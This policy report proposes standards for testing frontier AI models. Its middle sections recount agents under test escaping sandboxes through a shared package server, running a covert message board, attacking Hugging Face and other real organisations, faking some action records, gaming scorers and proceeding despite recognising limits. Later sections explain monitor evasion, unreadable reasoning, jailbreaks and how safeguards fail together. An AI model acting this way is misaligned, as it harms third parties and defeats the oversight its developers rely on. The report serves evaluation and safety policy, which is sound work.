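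Requiring developers only to choose a scoring rule in advance would not have been enough. METR already had a rule, which gave 11.3 hours, but METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A better clause might read: "Before testing, the developer shall define cheating and state how cheating attempts will be scored. It shall report the result with these attempts counted as failures, counted as successes, and excluded. If these results fall on different sides of the threshold, the developer shall treat the test as inconclusive."

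If a developer had set a threshold of 40 hours, Sol's result would be below it under the usual rule and above it under the other two. Under this clause, the developer could not have used the 11.3 hours to show that Sol was below the threshold. It would have had to repair the tasks and test again, or apply the safeguards for a model above the threshold. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often models cheat, so the developer should have to report any changes to them.

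METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but this evidence is not an independent measurement. A report should state which evidence supports its conclusion, who produced that evidence, and any limits on what the tester could publish. OpenAI had to approve METR's text, though METR writes that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

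### Leaked, faulty and saturated tests

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was long a standard test of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. In September, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

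Faulty items can hide a model's ability. A model that failed all 82 faulty problems and solved every other one would score only 83.6%. Leaked items can inflate the score, because the model may remember an answer it could not have worked out. Underestimating a dangerous capability is more serious than overestimating it, but a standard should guard against both. Biology tests can have faulty items too. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which scores on several biology benchmarks levelled off well below 100%, which suggests errors in the answer keys.

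The developer could find faulty items by having experts who did not write the test review the items that every model fails and a random sample of the rest. It could detect leaks by keeping some items private and writing new ones after training ends. If a model solves 82% of the old items but only 61% of new ones that people find equally hard, its training data probably included some of the old ones. An auditor could check both steps from the developer's records.

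A test becomes saturated when almost every model passes it. If one model scores 96% and its successor 98%, developers cannot tell from the test whether the successor is slightly or vastly more capable. An easy test is still useful when a model fails it, because it probably lacks the harder skill as well. A pass is the informative result on a very hard test. A developer therefore needs tests on both sides of its threshold, and a standard could require it to replace or add to a test once models score above, say, 90%.

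### Too little time before release

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. Testers need this time to adapt and run the test, fix software errors and study the results. A model may appear to lack an ability because a tool crashed or the model refused to answer, and testers often discover this only by reading its attempts.

Suppose a developer finishes its model on 1 September and plans to release it on 15 September. That leaves ten business days, half the suggested period. The developer could delay the release or start testing an earlier version in August. If it tests an earlier version, it should have to run a short set of the same tests on the final one. If the final model scored five points higher, the developer would at least know that the August results were too low.

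Besides time, testing requires qualified people and enough computing power. Under the Code, a test team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Three years of work in a relevant field can be enough, as can a PhD or having designed a widely used test. The budget must allow for long runs, repeated runs and engineers who can find faults in the set-up. A standard could require the developer to report the days, staff and computing power it planned for each test, and what the testers received. Large cuts would suggest that the developer had limited testing to meet its release date.

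### Showing that a capability is absent

Success at a dangerous task under fair conditions shows that a model has the capability, but failure may mean only that the testers didn't find the right prompt or tool. More attempts reduce the statistical uncertainty about the set-up tested, but the model might still succeed with a better one. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's capabilities depend on context, prompting and connected tools, and nobody can test every combination.

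STREAM proposes setting a "rule-out" score in advance on a test that is easier than the real task. For example, a model that cannot pick the right step in a laboratory procedure from a list of options is unlikely to guide someone through the whole procedure. This works well for weak models, but as models pass the easy tests, developers have to use harder tests to argue that the models still fall short of the real task, and it becomes less clear what score would be low enough to rule out the capability.

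Researchers have not agreed on how much elicitation makes a negative result convincing. For now, a standard could require developers to report a capability as "not found with this level of effort" instead of "absent", and to state the effort. It could also require a second team to spend a fixed time trying to beat the first team's result. If the first team scored 42% and the second scored 58% within two weeks, the first score would be below the model's limit. If the second team gained only one point, the developer would have better evidence that the model was near its limit, though not proof.

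### How long a result stays valid

A test result describes a model with particular tools at a particular time. Users may later find better prompts and build better scaffolding, so a model that completed 52 of 100 tasks in March could complete 63 in September without further training, and exceed a threshold of 60 after its release.

Repeating every test after every small change to a model would be expensive, so developers and evaluators reuse earlier results. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied partly on its earlier finding that further small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models operating outside human control. METR saw no critical changes in the new model's design, training incentives or access to tools, and estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend.

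The Code has a similar shortcut for a model that is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. If the older model later loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another reference model or do the full assessment.

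As with marginal risk, small increases in capability can add up unnoticed if the developer compares each model only with the previous one. A standard could prevent this by requiring the developer to compare every update with the last fully tested model and to repeat the full tests once the total change passes a stated limit.

A standard could also say that results expire after a set period, such as six months, or sooner if the model gets new tools or someone publishes a much better elicitation method. There is little evidence for any particular period. Developers could collect some by retesting old models with current tools each year and publishing how much the scores rose.

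## Testing whether a model acts outside its instructions

Besides capability tests, a standard needs tests of what a model tends to do without being asked. For example, if an engineer tells a model to free up space on a server, the model may be able to delete the company's backups, and the developer needs to know how often it would do so.

The clauses for capability tests don't suit tests of whether a model acts outside its instructions. Capability testers push a model towards its best result, which would spoil a test meant to measure how often the model departs from ordinary instructions. The model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Testers have to leave the model some room to misbehave, so the test can cause real harm, as happened several times in the summer of 2026.

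### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test without the filters that normally block hacking requests, to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with no direct internet access, but they could download software packages from a server inside the company.

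OpenAI invited staff from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

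OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of 898 tasks. Many of the tasks were impossible, and there are 198 that no model has ever solved. Agents that could not solve their task looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other on the package server. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in these messages.

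Agents also used flaws in the package server to reach the internet. On 10 July, one agent found and shared working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public. The next day, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran code on 41 production "workers", the units that process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

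OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. The sandboxes blocked direct connections to the internet, but they all depended on the same package server, which gave the agents a way around the block. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening, and connected it to its own agents only on 20 July, while investigating a separate alert.

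OpenAI had earlier warnings. Agents had started leaving each other messages in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access, around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board, but advised that the run could continue. After the server failed on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the known route and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents had reached the internet again by another route.

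A standard on test environments could require developers to treat any service that several sandboxes share as part of the sandbox, check that test tasks are solvable, and give the people who respond to alarms the authority to stop a test and a clear rule for doing so.

### What the agents were after

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of them were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flags. However, they worked on the assumption that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by a forbidden method. They attacked another company largely to get around this check, but OpenAI had not built one, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already knew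 how to produce.

The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators classified the motives using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and did not have time to check its classifications in detail. They had only six days at OpenAI and could not run the research model themselves.

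Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to use a hacked account to email a dataset's owner. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. In all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none where one tried to.

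### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

The Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, meant that they did.

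The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its targets were real in all four of its runs and continued anyway. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then decided on weak evidence that it was in a simulation. It published the package, and 15 real systems ran it. A newer research model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real. Anthropic sees a hint of improvement here, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

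A standard should require someone to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before the test begins, because a developer cannot rely on its partner's word that the environment is isolated. The contract should name who does this check.

Checking the isolation would not have prevented an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gives agents internet access and turns off some safety filters to see what they can do. From 25 to 28 July, agents working on two hacking challenges acted against real people and organisations. According to the technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, the attempts failed and AISI knows of no real-world harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions in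 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet, and Pinsent Masons lists this among the factors that may have contributed to the activity. A test with live internet access therefore needs a written list of permitted targets and forbidden actions, and someone watching the traffic from the start. AISI noticed unusual data transfers only on 28 July, the last day of the activity.

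METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### A failure of security or a sign of misaligned goals

Ordinary bad security may explain much of this. OpenAI's sandboxes shared a login to a server with unknown flaws, its staff let a suspicious run continue, and Anthropic's partner environment was open to the internet. Anthropic calls its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. On this reading,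 the models did what hacking tests reward, and the remedy is better containment.

But weak security does not explain why agents that recognised the attack as out of bounds went ahead with it. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure became more frequent during one of the research model's training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. Some of the agents in July also gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments that would help the others. This behaviour looks like a learned tendency, which could appear again in a well-secured environment whenever a task is hard enough.

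The attack is weaker evidence of hidden long-term goals. Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about deceiving humans, as opposed to the scorer, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Most plausibly, security failures made the attack possible, and a learned habit of passing tasks by any available means led the agents to attempt it. Developers can partly test this by repairing the environment, making every task solvable, stating the limits clearly, and seeing whether agents still try to get out. They should count attempts as well as successful escapes, since a good sandbox could prevent every escape without changing the agents' tendency to try.

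### When a model recognises the test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. They also found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested, so this awareness can distort test results.

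Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 1% of the tests it recognises and 6% of the tests it doesn't. If it recognises 2% of tests, its overall rate is 5.9%. If it recognises 20.6%, the rate is 5.0%, and if a later version recognises 80%, the rate is 2.0%. The developer would report that misbehaviour had fallen by two-thirds, from 5.9% to 2.0%, although the model was just as likely as before to misbehave when it did not suspect a test.

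A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so counting the runs in which it writes this gives only a minimum for the number in which it recognised the test. A model can also believe it is in a test when it isn't. Mythos 5 attacked real systems partly because it believed they were simulated, so "this is only a test" in a model's reasoning is no reason for a developer to dismiss what the model did.

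Test results also depend on the instructions and software used with the model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI repeated hacking tests with the instructions and software that its customers use, and found in preliminary experiments that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about the product, but it is weak evidence about research models that run inside the company without those controls. A developer should therefore test each model in the settings where people use it, including internal ones.

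### How readable a model's reasoning is

Much of the evidence on motives comes from the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a task. Developers also use automatic monitors to search this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The chain of thought may be becoming less useful as evidence. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its model card reported "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the chain of thought, according to The Stack. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition of this property as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that models of this class could evade the company's monitors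 under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try, so it is more evidence of the model's ability to evade monitors than of a tendency to do so.

The model's design may be a factor. Fortune (2026) reported in September that some of Astra's reasoning steps are not in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the original news report had caused undue alarm, and said the company had limited its use of the technique.

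An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning needs to know how likely the monitor checking that reasoning was to catch misbehaviour. If a monitor catches 90% of known cases of misbehaviour for one model and 60% for its successor, ten alerts for each suggest about 11 cases in the first model and about 17 in the second. A standard could require developers to measure this rate for each new model, compare it with the previous model's rate, and rely more on records of the model's actions if the rate has fallen.

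### What a standard can require now

A clause on isolation could read: "Before each test of an agent, the developer shall try to reach the internet, other test runs and its own internal systems from inside the test environment, including through shared services. It shall record the results and close any route that the test does not need." An auditor could repeat some of these attempts. Such a clause can delay work. OpenAI, which now requires its strictest safeguards for all cyber-related workloads, kept a significant number of runs paused until it had moved them to more secure environments.

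Developers should also have to log every action in a place the agent cannot reach. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they analysed contained false records of some actions. All the cases they saw were small experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different records, and an auditor should not have to guess which records to trust. A simple check would be to compare an agent's transcript with separate network logs.

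If a test affects outsiders, the developer should have to tell them, even when the attempt fails. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and contacted the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything. The notice should state what the agent accessed, when, and which credentials the organisation needs to replace. (Deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities are a separate question.)

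For tests of tendencies, the standard could require the developer to:

- use realistic tasks, tools and instructions, with some tasks that tempt the model to overstep without telling it to;
- run the riskiest of these tests in full simulation, where a mistake cannot reach anyone;
- report how often the model showed signs of recognising the test, and the results with and without those runs;
- report attempts to overstep separately from successes, and describe what controls were active.

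Stating a model's limits explicitly makes a test safer, but the test then can't show whether the model would respect unstated limits that a sensible employee would take for granted. A developer could state the limits in any test with live access and leave some unstated in simulations.

### Rare behaviour, groups of agents and faster research

No accepted method exists for estimating how often a model will do something rare. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 give a rate of about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten out of 122 give a rate of 8%, almost 2,000 times as high. The models, tasks and internet access differed, so neither figure is a general rate. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in 23,500, a developer would need about 70,000 runs without a single case. Yet if that rate held in ordinary use, a model with a million sessions a day would misbehave in about 43 of them.

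Tests can disagree about which of two models is more likely to act outside its instructions. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But in a fully simulated test that AISI reported in September, a pre-release version of Astra without its cyber filters completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Both results may be correct for their own set-ups, and nobody has established which better predicts behaviour in real use.

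Risks from groups of agents are even harder to test for, because tests of one agent at a time can miss them completely. If only one agent in 1,000 would start an unauthorised message board, a test of 100 single agents would probably find nothing, but among 10,000 agents working side by side, at least one would almost certainly do it. Others may then follow. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the July message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Nobody knows how many agents a test needs, or how long they must run, to reveal this kind of behaviour. For now, a standard could require developers to test groups at the largest scale they plan to use, and to treat communication between supposedly separate agents as a reason to stop.

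Developers also lack an agreed measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, although Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on it. The measure matters here because models that do more of a company's research have more opportunities to act outside their instructions. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count but can mislead. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes coding five times as fast, the project still takes 68% of the original time (60% + 8%), so it is only about 1.5 times as fast. Checking the results may also use up time saved on coding.

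Wijk and colleagues' investigation shows how difficult it can be to measure how much AI speeds up such work. They spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits on AI agents that read the transcripts, and write that the same work would have been infeasible in the time without them. But the agents also made errors that a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided, and the investigators expect that they missed some of these errors. Calculating the speed-up would require knowing how long people would have taken to do the same investigation to the same standard, and nobody ran that comparison.

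## Specifying safeguards and security, and showing that they work

If tests show that a model has a dangerous ability or tends to overstep its instructions, the developer needs safeguards to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The standard has to specify which safeguards the developer must have and what counts as evidence that they work. If it required only "appropriate safeguards", each auditor would have to decide what that means.

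### Kinds of safeguard

ISO/IEC Guide 51 ranks safety measures. A machine maker should first remove dangers through design, then add guards, and rely on warnings only for what remains, because guards can fail and people ignore warnings. Ziosi and colleagues arrange AI safeguards in a similar order, starting with training data and ending with measures outside the company, though they question whether developers can know in advance which will be most effective.

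A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Early evidence suggests that this can work for complex scientific knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as abusive language. Filters also make mistakes, especially across many languages. In October 2026, UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reported that filtering was effective in open-weight protein models but that the effect did not necessarily last after fine-tuning.

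Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, or use "unlearning" methods to suppress knowledge a model already has. Determined users can often get around both. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

Filters and monitors work outside the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model that then decides whether to block the answer. Another monitor checks for actions the user did not ask for. It runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes, and it does not cover every way of connecting to Astra. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions in the traffic it covers, but covers only 80% of traffic, would catch 72% overall. An attacker who knows which route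 is not covered can avoid the monitor.

Access limits reserve the most dangerous abilities for vetted users. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do this for their most capable cyber configurations. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack under its standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the company's programme for approved defenders. An attacker who steals an approved account would get much of that added capability, so the account checks need testing too.

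Some measures depend on people outside the company. For instance, a developer can report software flaws that its model finds, but the software's maintainers have to fix them.

For each kind of safeguard, a clause could require that it exists, specify its design or set a level of performance:

| Safeguard | Existence | Design | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer filters the data for stated dangerous topics | Subject experts choose the topics and check samples of what the filter kept and removed | The model stays below a stated score on dangerous tasks, even after a stated amount of fine-tuning |
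| Model training | The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests | The developer tests it with attack methods that it did not use in training | The model refuses a stated share of dangerous requests and answers a stated share of legitimate ones |
| Filters and monitoring | They run on every product that offers the model | Someone with authority to stop the activity receives the alerts | They catch a stated share of harmful activity within a stated time |
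| Access limits | The developer vets users before it gives them the riskiest abilities | It checks identity, purpose and account security | It turns away a stated share of false applications in a test |
| Outside measures | The developer reports flaws to the people who can repair them | It reports them early enough for repairs before release | A stated share of the serious flaws have repairs by release |

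Performance clauses suit refusals and filters best, because a tester can measure both. These clauses also need a limit on false alarms, since a model could otherwise satisfy them by refusing everything. In OpenAI's own biology tests, Astra gave safe responses to 99.8% of the most severe requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, twice Sol's rate. For outside measures, existence and design clauses are fairer, because a developer cannot make another company install a fix.

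### From a stated claim to evidence

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for safeguards against misuse. The hypothetical developer here wants to stop its model from helping people attack hospitals.

1. **State the requirement.** The developer writes down what the safeguards must prevent, who the attackers are and what it assumes about them. It might claim that three people without security training, with $5,000 and one month, cannot get useful help with an attack.
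2. **List the safeguards.** Some stop a user from getting harmful answers, some keep attackers from using the model at all, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. **Collect evidence.** This can include expert attempts to defeat the safeguards, fixed sets of requests and automated attacks. Third parties should produce some of the evidence or review it.
4. **Plan regular reassessment.** The developer decides when to repeat the tests, because people will find new ways around the safeguards.
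5. **Judge whether this is enough.** The developer explains why the evidence and the plan together support the original claim, and ideally lets outsiders criticise the explanation.

The attacker profile matters because almost any safeguard will stop some attackers. If the claim is that a safeguard can withstand three amateurs working for a month, a test by two experts who give up after an afternoon is poor evidence. A standard could require outside testers to spend at least as much effort as the attackers in the claim, and to report their hours, skills and level of access.

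Developers also have to repair a safeguard quickly after someone defeats it. If people find a new bypass every 60 days on average and the developer closes each one within three days, the model is exposed about 5% of the time. If repairs take 30 days, it is exposed half the time. The standard should measure repair time from when the bypass first worked, as far as the developer can establish that, because otherwise a company that took weeks to notice a problem could claim a fast repair.

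*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) accounts for the developer's response time when applying a risk limit. It assumes that a developer needs one month to notice a rising risk and change the deployment, though it calls that figure arbitrary. Suppose the limit is 10 in a million a year, and the current estimate is 8 in a million, growing by 30% a month. After a month the estimate would be 10.4, so the developer has to act now, while it is still below the limit.

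### What recent tests found

In spring 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got prohibited help on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They developed it in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

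A block rate would not have shown the main finding here. Safeguards that stop 99% of ordinary malicious requests still offer little protection against a skilled group if it can bypass all of them with six hours of work. The unverified update is a reason to add another clause: "The developer shall have outside testers test the configuration that it will release, and shall not present results for an earlier configuration as evidence about the later one."

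Astra's results in September were better. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI had instructed the programs that wrote the attacks to defeat its earlier models. On the other hand, half the attacks came from a program that was not used in Astra's training, and the test left out the filters that protect the released product. But attackers can keep trying, and ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

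Four private companies also tried to defeat Astra's full set of safeguards. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which stage had blocked a request, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI ran its own searches with access to the model's reasoning and internal safeguard policies. It found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing attacks, and added protections against them. These results are good evidence that the safeguards were harder to defeat than before. But OpenAI's account of the outside testing does not include the hours spent, so readers cannot tell how much effort went into it.

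Results also depend on who chooses the requests. The biosecurity group SecureBio found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. This is well below the figures from OpenAI's own biology tests, which used different requests. SecureBio has also noted that answers counted as failures can vary a lot in how dangerous they are. An auditor should therefore see the requests and a sample of the answers as well as the percentage.

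Safeguards need retesting after any change that could weaken them, such as a new version of the model, a new tool or a looser filter. OpenAI reran known jailbreaks on Astra and found no material loss of protection. A standard could require developers to at least rerun known jailbreaks after every such change, and also to have people who have not seen those jailbreaks search for new ones.

### Layers that fail together

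Developers use several safeguards because each will miss something. If a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, a filter and a monitor each miss 10% of them, and their failures are independent, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of those requests get past all three.

Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's misses are common to all three, perhaps because they all handle a certain language poorly. Then 2% of requests get past all three because of the shared weakness. Each safeguard misses about 8.2% of the remaining requests, and if those misses are independent, about another 0.05% of all requests get through. In total, about 2,050 of every 100,000 dangerous requests get through, roughly 20 times the first estimate of 100. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared 2% would still get through.

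Several safeguards can fail for the same reason, which engineers call common-cause failure. AI safeguards are prone to it when developers train them on the same examples, build them from the same model or write them from the same list of dangers. Attackers make it worse because they look for requests that every layer misses. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. This is a sensible design, but separate training does not prove that they fail independently.

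The developer can measure the overlap fairly easily by running the same 1,000 attacks against each safeguard alone and then against all of them together. If each of three safeguards misses 100 attacks, and 20 of those get past all three, the combined failure rate is 2% rather than the 0.1% found by multiplying the individual rates. A standard could forbid developers from multiplying failure rates unless they have run this test, and require them to include attacks that testers designed against the whole system.

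Layers can also help when an attacker has to make many requests. An attacker who needs 20 useful answers from a filter that misses 10% of requests would have to make about 200 requests and would set off about 180 alerts. A developer that suspends accounts after ten alerts would probably stop this person early. An attacker can avoid most of that protection with a universal jailbreak, which lets nearly every request pass without an alert, or with a supply of new accounts.

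### Security against theft

Anyone who steals a model's weights (its parameters) can run it without the developer's filters, monitoring or access limits, and can fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. The institute's principles for misuse safeguards do not cover theft, so a standard needs separate clauses on security.

The usual reference is a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, explains that it identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimates which attackers could carry out each one. It then defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

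| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those same agencies |

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), each signatory sets a Security Goal specifying the attackers its security must withstand, instead of being assigned one of these levels. These attackers must include insiders and non-state outsiders, so the minimum is close to SL3. METR's example framework explicitly calls for at least SL3. The EU Code exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is already available for download, since a thief would gain little.

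Developers' claims are hard to compare because they use different terms. For Astra, OpenAI lists encryption, access controls, limits on outgoing data and special detection of weight theft, but its section on security controls does not name a RAND level or the attackers these measures should stop. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended RAND levels, with higher ones for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic said in 2025 that its stronger security standard was meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that singled the company out. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, and said that nobody states this publicly.

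A standard could require developers to name the attackers they defend against, map their controls to a RAND security level, and have outsiders attempt a theft. For some controls, it could also set a direct performance requirement, such as a limit on how much data the servers can send out. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the servers can send out 1 gigabyte a second, a thief needs about 33 minutes to copy them. If the servers can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, the theft takes 200 days, which leaves much more time to notice it.

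The requirements for SL5, the highest security level, are the least settled. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at them, and argues that AI data centres need their own security standards, which should be easy to update and let researchers stay productive. Auditors can test defences against criminals by hiring people with similar skills, but they can't test defences against foreign intelligence services this way, so the evidence at SL4 and SL5 will have to come mostly from design reviews and from government agencies that know how such attackers operate.

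### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can never withdraw the model, and it cannot filter requests, watch for misuse or suspend users when the model runs on other people's computers. Refusal training remains at first, but users can remove it. A standard should not let the developer count any of these safeguards as reducing the published model's risk, even if the developer also offers a filtered version on its own servers.

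The remaining safeguards have to be applied before release or come from outside the company. The developer can filter the training data, fine-tune a version of the model for dangerous tasks and test it, and offer the model through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights. Barrett and colleagues include staged release among their controls, and recommend that developers record the options they considered and the reasons for their choice. The developer can also warn those who would have to deal with misuse. If these measures don't bring the risk below the limit, the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

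Developers who test data filtering should report how much fine-tuning the filter withstands. For example, an unfiltered model might score 60% on a set of dangerous biology tasks and the filtered model 20%. After $1,000 of fine-tuning, the filtered model scores 24%, and after $50,000 it scores 55%. The developer should then claim only that the filter protects against amateurs, because it barely slows a well-funded group.

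Openness also helps defenders. Outside researchers can examine an open model in ways that a closed one does not allow, and build protections for it. A hospital can use an open model to check its own software for flaws without sending confidential code to another company or waiting for approval. Closed models sometimes block such work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend", including for legitimate security work.

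Attackers can use an openly released model too, and they can exploit a software flaw as soon as they find it, whereas a hospital may need months to install a repair. Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on the danger. The argument that it does is stronger for software than for biological weapons, because people can repair software far faster than they can develop and distribute a vaccine.

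The comparison also depends on which other models are available. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. If a closed model reaches a dangerous level in January, an open one could follow between May and August. Releasing an open model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already public. The lag also means that a closed developer's safeguards may give defenders only about half a year to prepare, so access for defenders and repairs to important software should start well before then.

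### How much credit safeguards deserve

There is no accepted way to convert the result of a safeguard test into a reduction in risk. In the earlier ransomware example, hospitals suffered 0.1 successful attacks a year without the model and 0.2 with it. A developer whose filter blocks 98% of test requests might claim that the model adds only 2% of the extra 0.1, for a total of 0.102, but criminals can retry, rephrase and share what works. If the safeguards stop only half the groups from getting the help they need, the total is 0.15. If a universal jailbreak circulates freely, the total could return to 0.2.

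UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes one way to connect safeguard tests to risk. Testers estimate how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards, and an "uplift model" estimates how many attackers would persist and succeed. This structure is sound because effort is closer to what attackers care about than a block rate is. However, it needs an estimate of how people respond to obstacles, which is hard to get because criminals can't be surveyed. A standard could require the developer to show the residual risk under several assumptions, including one in which the most important safeguard fails completely.

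Partial evidence is also hard to use. Ziosi and colleagues ask how a developer should treat a test that finds some weaknesses, or a limited search that finds none. Under a cautious rule, the developer would rely on a safeguard only against attackers no stronger than the testers, and only until the next important change to the model or its safeguards.

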